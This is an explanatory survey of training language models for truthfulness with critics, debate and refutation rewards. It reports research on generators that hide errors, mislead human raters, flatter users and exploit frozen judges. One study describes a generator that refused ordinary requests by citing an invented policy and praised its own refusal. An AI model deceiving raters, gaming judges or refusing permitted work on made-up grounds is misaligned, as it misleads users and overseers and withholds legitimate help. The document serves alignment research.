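# Critic models and refutation as a training signal for truthfulness

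## What a critic model is and how refutation becomes a reward

A critic model is a language model that looks for an error in another model's answer and states what the error is. The first critics assisted people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critical comments on summaries to help human evaluators find flaws. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critics to point out problems in computer code. A critic can also be used more directly in training. The model that wrote the answer then loses reward if the critic's objection holds up and gains reward if it fails. A refutation here is a claim that a specific part of the answer is false, stated precisely enough that something other than the critic can check it.

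*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known early form of the idea, a game in which two models answer a question and then take turns making statements. A human judge picks the winner, and each model is trained to win. More recent methods often replace the human with another model or a mechanical check, and give the two players different jobs.

### How a reward trains a language model

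A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words and drawing from them, so one prompt can yield many different answers. Reinforcement learning exploits this variety. The model writes several answers, something gives each answer a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become likelier. A simple version of the update, which Lambert (2025) derives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, looks like this:

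Δθ ∝ (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters θ to make y more probable. The reward is r, and b is a baseline, in the simplest case the average reward of the batch. Each update makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. Training repeats this over thousands or millions of batches, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The formula has no term for truth, so what the model learns depends on where r comes from.

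In the method that made chatbots popular, r comes from human preferences. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which is a language model adapted to output a single number, to predict those choices. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. If answer 1 scores one point higher, this probability is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The model can then score any number of new answers without a person present, but the score only predicts what a rater would prefer, and a rater can prefer a false answer to a true one.

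The score can also come from an AI judge. Developers give an existing language model a written instruction, the question and the answer, and convert its verdict into a number. As Lambert describes, they may ask the model which of two answers is better, much as they would ask a human rater. They may also ask a narrower question. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ask the judge whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They query the judge eight times and average the votes, so an answer judged correct six times earns 0.75.

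Math problems with a known final answer hardly need a judge, since a program can compare the model's answer with the reference and assign a reward of 1 or 0. Free-form writing has no single reference answer. A biography can be right or wrong in dozens of places, and a computer program can fail on inputs that nobody thought to list. One could check everything, which takes more work as the answer gets longer, or use a reward model to get a rough estimate of the overall quality. A third option is to have a critic search for the weakest point and then check only that.

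### The roles and one training step

The generator is the model being trained to give better answers. Other names for it in the literature are prover, proposer, policy and Alice. The critic reads the generator's answer and produces an objection. Either a judge or a validator then rules on the objection. A judge is a model that forms an opinion about whether the answer, or the objection, is right. A validator is a check that does not rely on a model's overall opinion of the answer, such as running a test case or comparing one claim with a reference text. One model can fill more than one of these roles. For example, Kenton and colleagues use a single model with different prompts as both generator and critic, and a weaker model as the judge.

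*RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, illustrates one training step with a validator. The generator receives an instruction and writes several answers. For each answer, the critic proposes one requirement that the answer probably fails, such as getting a particular date right or handling a particular input correctly. The validator tests only that requirement. If the answer fails, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator receives 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed.

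These numbers determine the updates. *RLAC* separates the generator's answers that survived from those that did not, and trains the generator to make the first group more likely relative to the second. The critic can learn in the same way. It proposes several objections to one answer, and the update favours those that exposed a real failure over those that the validator rejected. The two updates can also alternate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), the generator trains against a frozen critic, and then the critic trains on material from that round while the generator is frozen.

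When a judge replaces the validator, the step works the same way, except that the judge's votes split the reward. If a fraction r of the votes goes to the generator, the generator receives r and the critic receives 1 − r, so an answer with six votes out of eight gives the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues also try a longer version in which the generator writes a rebuttal before the judge votes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic may agree with the proposed answer instead of attacking it, and the judge then sees that agreement alongside the answer.

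All of this happens during training. Once training ends, the generator can answer users alone, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei note about debate. If the method has worked, its effect is already in the generator's parameters.

### A biography with two false claims

Suppose the generator writes a short biography of Marie Curie containing ten factual claims, eight of them true. The two false claims are that she was born in Kraków (it was Warsaw) and that she won her second Nobel Prize in 1921 (it was 1911). The critic is allowed to name one claim, which a validator then checks against an encyclopedia.

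A validator of this kind already exists in outline. *FActScore* (2023) breaks a generated biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and labels each as supported or not. Applied to all ten claims, that procedure would give the biography 8 out of 10. The critic game uses only one such check. If the critic picked a claim at random, it would hit a false one 20% of the time, and the generator's expected reward would be 0.8. Suppose, however, that the critic has some skill and names a false claim 70% of the time. Then

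expected reward of the generator = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

and the critic's expected reward is 0.7. A perfect critic would drive the generator's reward to 0, even though most of the biography is true. The reward therefore does not measure the share of true claims. The better the critic, the closer the reward comes to asking whether the answer contains any false claim at all, which is the standard that *RLAC* sets out to train for and derives formally.

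The average reward in a batch of such biographies is 0.3, which can serve as the baseline b. The update gives each unrefuted biography a weight of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and each refuted one a weight of −0.3. This shifts the generator towards whatever the unrefuted biographies have in common.

Ideally, they have accuracy in common. If the generator corrects both errors, a reliable validator will reject every objection the critic raises, so the reward is 1. Correcting only one error also raises the reward. If the critic notices each false claim independently and with equal probability, and names a true claim when it notices neither, then a 70% success rate against two errors means it notices each one about 45% of the time. A biography with one error left therefore gets an average reward of about 0.55.

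The generator can also say less, either by dropping the two doubtful claims and keeping the eight true ones, or by writing that Curie "later won a second Nobel Prize" without giving the year. Both bring the reward to 1 without any false statements. Taken further, they lead to a one-sentence biography that nobody could dispute, so a designer who wants informative answers has to require them separately, for instance by fixing the length. The generator can also keep the errors and word them so that the critic misses them, which is the worst option for the reader. If this cuts the critic's success rate from 70% to 40%, the generator's reward doubles to 0.6, even though the biography contains the same errors.

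If the validator is sound, the critic gets no reward for objecting to a true claim, so it has to learn where the generator tends to go wrong. The one loophole is to attribute to the biography a false claim that it does not contain, so the validator in *RLAC* checks both that the claim appears in the text and whether it is correct. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, the original method also numbers the sentences and has the critic answer with a number.

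### Truthfulness and reward hacking

The biography game rewards claims that match the encyclopedia, whatever the generator believes. This fits the distinction that *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) draws between truthfulness and honesty. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, and honest (or sincere) if it believes everything it states. A sincere system can be wrong, and a system could in principle state truths that it does not believe. Both properties come in degrees, so for a refutation reward, truthfulness means the extent to which a model's statements are true. The paper prefers truthfulness to honesty as a standard partly because people can check a statement against the world without first deciding what it means for a machine to believe something. It also warns that rewarding both honesty and a convenient falsehood could produce a system that comes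 to believe the falsehood.

Under this definition, as they acknowledge, a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful. The one-sentence biography is a mild case of this, truthful but of little use. A rise in the share of true claims does not by itself show whether a generator has learned more or learned to say less.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure breaks down under enough pressure. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) restates a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a stand-in reward is unhackable, relative to the true one, if raising the expected stand-in reward can never lower the expected true reward. By this definition, the reward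 in the biography game is hackable. The generator could write a new biography with three false claims out of ten, all so obscure that the critic finds one of them only 20% of the time. The reward would then rise from 0.3 to 0.8, while the number of true claims would fall from eight to seven.

### Three ways the game goes wrong

Irving, Christiano and Amodei argue for debate on the grounds that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Where this is true, the generator can earn reward most easily by being accurate. The claim can fail in three places. Below, verbs such as "hide" and "persuade" describe the behavior that the updates select for, whether or not either model intends it.

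The generator may hide its errors from the critic. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses an extreme case, the obfuscated argument, in which an opponent can do no better than guess at random which step is false. In the biography, a random guess finds an error 20% of the time, so the generator's reward returns to 0.8 even though both errors remain. Even a perfectly accurate validator would not prevent this, because it checks only the claim the critic submits.

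Training can also fail when the critic finds the error but the generator persuades the judge to dismiss the objection. Suppose the critic correctly names Warsaw, and the generator replies by citing a nonexistent parish register in Kraków. A validator with an encyclopedia would still side with the critic, but a judge that sees only the exchange might believe the generator. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises this worry about questions where a misleading argument can let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. If the judge is fooled, the update reinforces the generator's false claim and discourages the critic from making sound objections.

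In the third failure, the critic persuades the judge of an invalid objection. For example, the biography correctly dates Curie's first Nobel Prize to 1903, but the critic's objection gives the year as 1904, with a plausible story about a postponed ceremony, and the judge accepts it. Critics do not need adversarial training to produce such objections. McAleese and colleagues list as a limitation of their code critics that "hallucinated bugs" could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Inside a training loop, the generator loses reward for a true sentence and becomes less likely to write it again. The critic's incentive to make convincing but invalid objections also grows as the generator improves. Once a biography has no errors left, the critic can get no reward from a sound validator, but it can still get the full reward by convincing a judge.

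## Why a truthfulness reward can be separated from rater approval

A rater can only mark down the errors they notice. Suppose that an answer is wrong with probability e, and that a rater who reads a wrong answer notices the error with probability d. If the rater approves of every answer in which they notice nothing wrong, then

approval = 1 − e·d

If 40% of answers are wrong (e = 0.4) and the rater notices half of the errors (d = 0.5), the rater approves 80% of answers. Halving the generator's error rate raises approval to 90% (1 − 0.2 × 0.5). Approval also rises to 90% if the generator makes as many errors as before but words them so that the rater notices only half as many (1 − 0.4 × 0.25). Training on approval rewards the two changes equally, but the share of answers that are wrong and still approved falls from 20% to 10% when the generator removes errors and rises to 30% when it hides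 them.

Hiding errors also weakens the incentive to remove them later, because the value of accuracy is proportional to d. At d = 0.5, a generator with e = 0.4 could gain 0.2 by becoming perfectly accurate. Once d has dropped to 0.1, it could gain only 0.04.

Real raters also reject some correct answers. If they do so with probability f, the formula becomes

approval = 1 − f − e·(d − f)

so accuracy pays only to the extent that d exceeds f. Where the rater holds a false belief, f can be the larger of the two. A rater who rejects 60% of the answers that contradict the belief, and only 10% of those that repeat it, approves at a rate of 0.4 + 0.5e, which is highest when the generator is always wrong.

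### Approval and accuracy in a human study

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and accuracy separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preference-based method described above). They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote Python programs, which the researchers could run against an average of 34 tests per problem. The raters were 35 freelancers for the reading task and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

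For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on human ratings of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

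| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that raters caught (d) | Raters' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 53.3% → 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 59.0% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 70.4% → 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Accuracy barely changed; *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a change of −1.8 points for the first row. The simple formula comes close to the measured approval here. About half of the answers were wrong both before and after training, so a 23.5-point fall in d should raise approval by about 12 points. After the model was trained on the task-specific ratings, raters did worse than chance.

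The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued consistently for one option, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched sides partway through. Wrong programs, including some that failed most of the full test set, passed all the tests that raters wrote. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on the known answers. This raised accuracy, and raters approved of wrong answers far less often than after training on the stand-ins for approval.

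Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the reading experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The training code cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of the excerpts lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could penalise an implausible argument but could not recognise a wrong choice. When they gave the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the stories cut again, the newer model stayed near chance, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

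Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings or the task-specific experiment, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original researchers told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators work under similar limits. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens (word pieces), which alone could explain why the trained model wrote denser code that raters found harder to read. The original study is therefore good evidence of what a generator learns when its reward cannot detect errors, but weak evidence of how often a well-built training process has that flaw. It also used small models that are now about three years old.

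### Sycophancy

More recent work has concentrated on errors that raters are inclined to share. Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated or implied belief even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which training increases it. In the idealised form of preference training that they analyse, the trained model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

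π_base(y | x) · exp(β·r(x, y))

where π_base is the model before this training, r is the reward, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high reward. Suppose the base model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and the reward model scores those answers one point higher than the ones that correct the user. With β = 1, the share of sycophantic answers rises to 0.3 × 2.718 / (0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7), or about 54%. If the base model endorses the belief only 1% of the time, the same reward raises the share to less than 3%. A model that is already confident of the facts is thus hard to corrupt in this way. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues often found reward models that favoured agreement, and this tilt shifted the trained model's answers in every configuration they tried.

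This bias comes from the people whose choices the reward model predicts. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews the evidence, including Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic preference data, which found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

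Asking which answer is more accurate gives a different result from asking which is more agreeable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a more and a less sycophantic chatbot on questions that contained a misconception. The more sycophantic chatbot was judged more validating 90% of the time but more accurate only 23% of the time, while the less sycophantic one was judged more accurate 68% of the time. A model's tendency to defer also affects attempts to check its work. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, although the question added no new information.

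### A critic in the rater's place

Replacing the rater with a critic and an arbiter (a judge or a validator) does not remove the generator's incentive to hide errors. The generator's expected reward is still 1 − e·d, where d is now the probability that the critic names a real error in a wrong answer and the arbiter upholds the objection. With e = 0.4 and a strong critic that brings d to 0.9, the reward is 0.64. The generator can raise it to 0.82 by halving e, or by getting enough errors past the critic or the arbiter to halve d.

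A reward based on refutation can remove the penalty for unwelcome truths. If the validator is sound, objections to a true claim always fail (f = 0), whether or not anyone likes the claim. Sycophancy then has no special advantage, because agreeing with a user's false belief is an error the critic can find. In this sense a truthfulness reward can be separate from approval, though it remains open to other kinds of reward hacking.

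Developers can also retrain a critic after every update to the generator. They cannot do this with human raters, whose ability to notice errors depends on their time, attention and knowledge. Suppose the generator halves d from 0.9 to 0.45 by hiding its errors, which raises its reward to 0.82. If retraining the critic returns d to 0.9, the reward falls back to 0.64. If the generator had halved its error rate instead, it would have kept the 0.82. So when developers keep detection high, the generator can only increase its reward lastingly by becoming more accurate. This correction requires retraining the critic, and it works only if the critic can learn to find the hidden errors, which the obfuscated arguments mentioned earlier may prevent.

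### How much approval each arbiter contains

The reward depends most on human approval when a person rates the answer, less when a frozen AI judge does, even less when an external validator checks a claim, and least when a program compares the answer with a known solution.

A frozen AI judge can bring approval back indirectly, since its developers have usually already trained it on human preferences. Those preferences have less influence when the judge is asked a narrow question, such as whether a final answer is correct, than when it is asked to pick the better answer. Even then, the verdict depends on the judge. In one condition of *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), two judges labelled the same answers, and a DeepSeek model called 6.67% of them sycophantic while GPT-4o-mini called 35.30% sycophantic. The judges seemed to disagree about hedged answers that neither endorsed nor refuted a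 false premise. Some of the gap came from inconsistency, because on factual questions GPT-4o-mini marked 11.6% of answers both as correct and as endorsing the misconception. A generator trained under the more lenient judge could learn that hedging isn't penalised. Judges can also be fooled more often as training goes on, as the next section discusses.

An external validator doesn't depend on a rater's approval, but people still choose what it checks. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the validator rewarded programs for passing two tests, and the generator learned to write wrong programs that passed. The researchers had chosen the tests to imitate human raters, and the reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one human and another. A validator can therefore miss the same errors as a human rater, so its value for truthfulness depends on the range of errors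 it can detect.

Known answers usually come from people too. For the reading questions, three to five evaluators without a time limit had determined the correct choice. They judged the question without seeing a persuasive model-written argument, so the generator could not influence their verdict. But a reward based on known answers covers only the part of the output that has one. In the control experiment, nothing rewarded better explanations, and raters generally found the model's explanations unconvincing.

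Shapira and colleagues draw a related distinction between rewards that favour agreement. If the reward is supposed to track correctness, the designer has specified it badly and can look for the fault, but a preference-based reward may accurately record what the raters liked.

### Combining truth with usefulness

When refutation is the only reward signal, the generator has a strong incentive to say little, as it did in the biography game. If each claim is false with probability 0.05, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims contains an error with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. By dropping nine of the claims, the generator reduces e to 0.05 without learning anything. One of the critics discussed in a later section did lead to shorter answers.

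A designer can add a second score U for usefulness, such as the share of the requested facts that the answer supplies, or the output of a preference model. Let T be 1 if the answer survives the critic and 0 if it does not. The two scores can be combined by summing or by gating:

summed reward = T + λU

gated reward = T × U

In the sum, λ sets how much usefulness counts. Under the gate, a refuted answer gets nothing, however useful it is.

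Rewarding usefulness only when an answer passes the critic affects how much the generator learns to say. Suppose a user wants ten facts, the generator has an 80% chance of being right about each, and the critic never misses an error. An answer with k facts passes with probability 0.8^k and has usefulness k/10, so its expected reward is 0.8^k × k/10. This is 0.08 for one fact and 0.11 for all ten, but the generator gets the most reward, about 0.16, by giving four or five facts and leaving out the rest.

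The expected sum is 0.8^k + λk/10, which is always largest at either k = 0 or k = 10. If λ is below about 0.89, the best answer contains no facts. Above that, the best answer contains all ten, despite an 89% chance of being refuted, because the usefulness bonus outweighs the expected loss. A usefulness score that gives less credit for each additional fact would make this result less extreme.

Gating also has drawbacks. Early in training, when the critic may refute almost every answer, the generator gets hardly any signal about usefulness. A single invalid objection also reduces the reward to zero if the arbiter upholds it. And if a preference model supplies U, the reward again depends on human approval. Summing then lets a pleasing answer make up for a refuted claim. Gating counts approval only for answers that survive the critic, but an error that pleases raters and escapes the critic still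 receives the full reward.

Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the preference reward and subtracting a penalty for agreement, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. This addresses one known bias of raters, but not the errors they miss for other reasons, such as a wrong date that looks plausible.

### Keeping people as the source of trust

Some researchers want to keep humans as the judges and use AI to improve their judgement. Bowman's 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, on work at New York University and Anthropic, describes the aim as getting trustworthy answers to questions that no human could otherwise answer. He wants a person to understand why an answer is correct before people rely on it, without having to take the model's word for it. In his version of debate, the models must support their claims with evidence that the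 human judge can check, and their reward depends on the judge's confidence. The judge can stay at 50% if neither side has made a complete case, even if one has clearly argued better. In terms of the formula, this approach is meant to raise a person's d, and it lets them withhold a verdict when d is likely to be low.

Critics that assist raters serve the same purpose. In 2022 experiments at OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues had some writers deliberately put a subtle flaw into a summary. Reviewers working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, while those who also saw eight model-written critiques found it 45% of the time. Assistance also lowered the average rating of ordinary model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The share of reviewers' criticisms that were valid was similar without help (73%) and with it (71%), so assisted reviewers did not catch more flaws simply by accepting worse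 objections.

These gains came on a fairly easy task. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary, and that the real test would be tasks they find much harder. The models were also better at recognising flawed answers than at stating the flaws, and larger models did not close this gap. A human judge who depends on such a critic may therefore never learn of some problems the critic could recognise.

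McAleese and colleagues applied the approach to harder material with CriticGPT, a code critic built from a GPT-4 model. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and recorded each one. They checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases.

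The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer examined the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers found such a problem in 6% of cases. The comparison may overstate the benefit of reading a critique, because the first group contained only answers the critic had flagged as suspicious.

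Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more false alarms and trivial complaints. The models invented bugs more often than human reviewers did. Contractors who edited the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and included fewer invented ones. A false alarm that the rater believes raises f. If assistance lifts d from 0.5 to 0.7 but also lifts f from 0 to 0.1, the incentive for accuracy, d − f, rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. McAleese and colleagues did not train a code-writing model on ratings made with the critic's help, because the experiment would have been too expensive. Their work assumes that better detection leads to a more accurate generator.

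Human approval can also affect the reward through the critic. CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of critiques, so it could in principle be rewarded for objections that merely sound right. The inserted bugs reduce this risk because the rater knows at least one error that a good critique should mention.

Critic-RM, a reward model that writes a critique before it gives a score, depends more directly on preferences. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a model write several critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. They keep a pair of answers for training only if the answer labelled as preferred has the higher average score. The resulting reward model was 3.7 to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and AI judges. But if raters preferred a false answer and the critiques correctly scored the other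 one higher, the filter discards the pair. Their mathematics data largely avoid this problem, since the preferred answer there is one that reached the correct solution.

Later reward models that write critiques differ in whether they use human feedback. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human-written critiques and tests how many of their points a model's critique recovers. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains critiques without human feedback by rewarding those that resemble the model's other critiques of the same material, so it can also reward errors the model makes consistently.

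In a trial from Bowman's own programme, people served as both debaters and judges, and the judges answered questions about stories they could see only in excerpts. They reached 84% accuracy with debate, about ten points higher than with a single adviser who might be dishonest. After months of practice, they still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7% of questions. In the early experiments with AI debaters, a version of Anthropic's Claude 2 replaced the human judge. It had learned the task from known correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 73% to 78% as training progressed, according to Bowman's slides. The goal was human supervision, but the training reward in these experiments came from an AI judge and so, indirectly, from known answers.

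Bowman left open whether people have blind spots that no amount of feedback can train away. If they do, d would stay low for errors in those blind spots, even when an honest opponent points out the mistake to a practised judge.

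## What happens when the judge or critic is fixed

A fixed judge makes the same mistakes at the end of training as at the start, while the generator changes with every update. The generator gets thousands of attempts at producing wrong answers that the judge accepts. Once d, the share of errors that the judge catches, begins to fall, nothing restores it. A fixed critic has the same weakness, as the next section's comparison of fixed and co-trained critics illustrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported the general pattern in 2022, when they found that training against a fixed reward model first improves the true quality of answers and then damages it. More recent experiments vary the judge, often called a verifier, to find out what makes it fail.

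### Small generators against frozen judges

In the preprint *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. After training on 2,000 worked solutions, the models solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Wang then trained each model for 150 to 250 updates against a frozen judge, which was given the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. The judge answered Yes or No to whether the final answer was correct, and the reward ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how strongly it favoured Yes.

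For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. The table shows some of the results after 150 updates. The values of d come from solutions sampled during training, and the other figures come from the held-out problems.

| Generator | Source of reward | Solutions accepted | Accuracy | Wrong solutions rejected (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
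| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B judge | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 57% → 1% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 55% → 1% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B judge | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 74% → 14% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B judge | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 84% → 53% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 78% → 46% |
| 0.5B | True labels | – | 33% → 32% | – |
| 1.5B | True labels | – | 61% → 65% | – |

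The 1.5B judge ended up accepting nearly all of the small generator's solutions, although nine in ten were wrong. The 7B judge did better, but it still eventually accepted about half of the wrong solutions, and the generator learned no more mathematics from it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a rising reward goes with falling accuracy. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) Let p be the share of answers that the judge accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the judge never rejects a correct answer, accuracy is p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

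p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

The left side is the accuracy lost as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q, rises, and the right side is the accuracy gained as the judge accepts more answers. When Wang paired the 0.5B generator with the 1.5B judge, q started at 51% or more, since only 33% of solutions were correct and the judge accepted 68%. By the end it was about 91%. Moya and colleagues also find a feedback loop, in which wrong answers contribute more to the next update as their share of the accepted answers grows.

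When Wang used true labels to reward the 1.5B generator for correct answers, its accuracy on a larger set of 500 problems rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were responsible for its lack of progress in the earlier runs. The 0.5B generator gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. That model may have been unable to learn much in 150 updates, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge is not evidence against that judge. However, it collapsed under the weak judges and nothing similar happened with true labels, which is evidence against the weak judges.

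A developer watching the training samples could have missed the problem, because the accuracy of sampled solutions rose early in 11 of Wang's 12 pairings. In the four of these that Wang examined, most of the rise came from the generator giving its most probable answer more consistently, and that answer was correct no more often than before.

The wrong solutions that the judges accepted look like ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B generator correctly computed 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge scored the solution 0.82. Among 220 accepted solutions that the scoring program had marked wrong, the most common fault was a wrong plan, such as a missing step (127 cases), followed by arithmetic errors (54). The untrained generator already made mistakes like these,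 and the judges already accepted some of them, so training mostly made existing errors more frequent.

### Judge quality or the capability gap

Wang asked whether the judge's own quality or the gap in ability between judge and generator determines how badly training exploits the judge. If the gap does, every fixed judge eventually becomes unsafe as generators improve, whereas a good judge would stay useful if only its own quality mattered. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the generator.

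Judge quality was measured as the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. Judges that did better on this measure before training were exploited less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The depth of exploitation correlated less strongly with the capability gap (−0.30, with an interval that included zero). The speed of exploitation also seemed to depend on the judge. The 3B judge had a larger advantage over its 0.5B generator than the 7B judge had over its 1.5B generator, so the gap explanation predicts that the 3B judge would be exploited more slowly. Instead, its exploitation reached the halfway mark after about 26 updates, compared with 90 for the 7B judge.

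Twelve pairings are too few to tell whether the two correlations differ. The interval for their difference reaches zero, and it is too narrow because the pairings share judges and generators. Only one judge was smaller than its generator, and the two solved problems about equally well, so the experiment hardly tests a judge weaker than the model it supervises. Size alone is also a poor guide to how exploitable a judge is. Three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37 (Qwen2.5), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo-2) on a scale where 0 means no new exploitation and 1 means that the judge accepts everything.

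The study covers one task, with two to four runs per pairing. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang reports checking the figures. In an audit of 300 accepted solutions that the scoring program had marked wrong, 17 were correct. Twelve of those came from the 1.5B generator with the 7B judge, so the table slightly overstates the exploitation of that judge.

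### Judges that reason before scoring

Wang's judges answered in one word. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale compared the two kinds on general user requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others also learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning.

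Generators trained against the direct judges earned nearly the maximum reward from them, but by the end of training their scores from gpt-oss-120b had dropped. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the drop. Generators trained against the reasoning judges earned steadily better scores from gpt-oss-120b, improving slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 updates.

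When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of these generators, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they found that it had stopped answering requests. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, cited a made-up platform policy against such essays, marked the response as finished, and added an assessment praising the refusal. All of the 100 or so outputs they inspected used the same strategy. They rewrote the large model's instructions to target the strategy, but it still worked. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard and preferred this generator's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

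A second judge's approval is therefore weak evidence that a generator has improved, and the same problem arises with ensembles. The large model here was used to train the reasoning judge, so the two may well have shared blind spots, but GPT-4.1 had no part in the training. The study also had no ground truth, because its standard was another model's judgments. The reasoning judges would have looked successful if no human had read the outputs.

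A judge's agreement with the standard before training did not predict whether it would fail. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a direct 14B judge with a written marking guide scored 89.7, but the generators trained with it still exploited it. A 4B reasoning judge scored only 85.9 and produced the generator that fooled everyone. An 8B reasoning judge that never saw the large model's reasoning scored 86.0 and failed as the direct judges did.

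### Judges with a rubric

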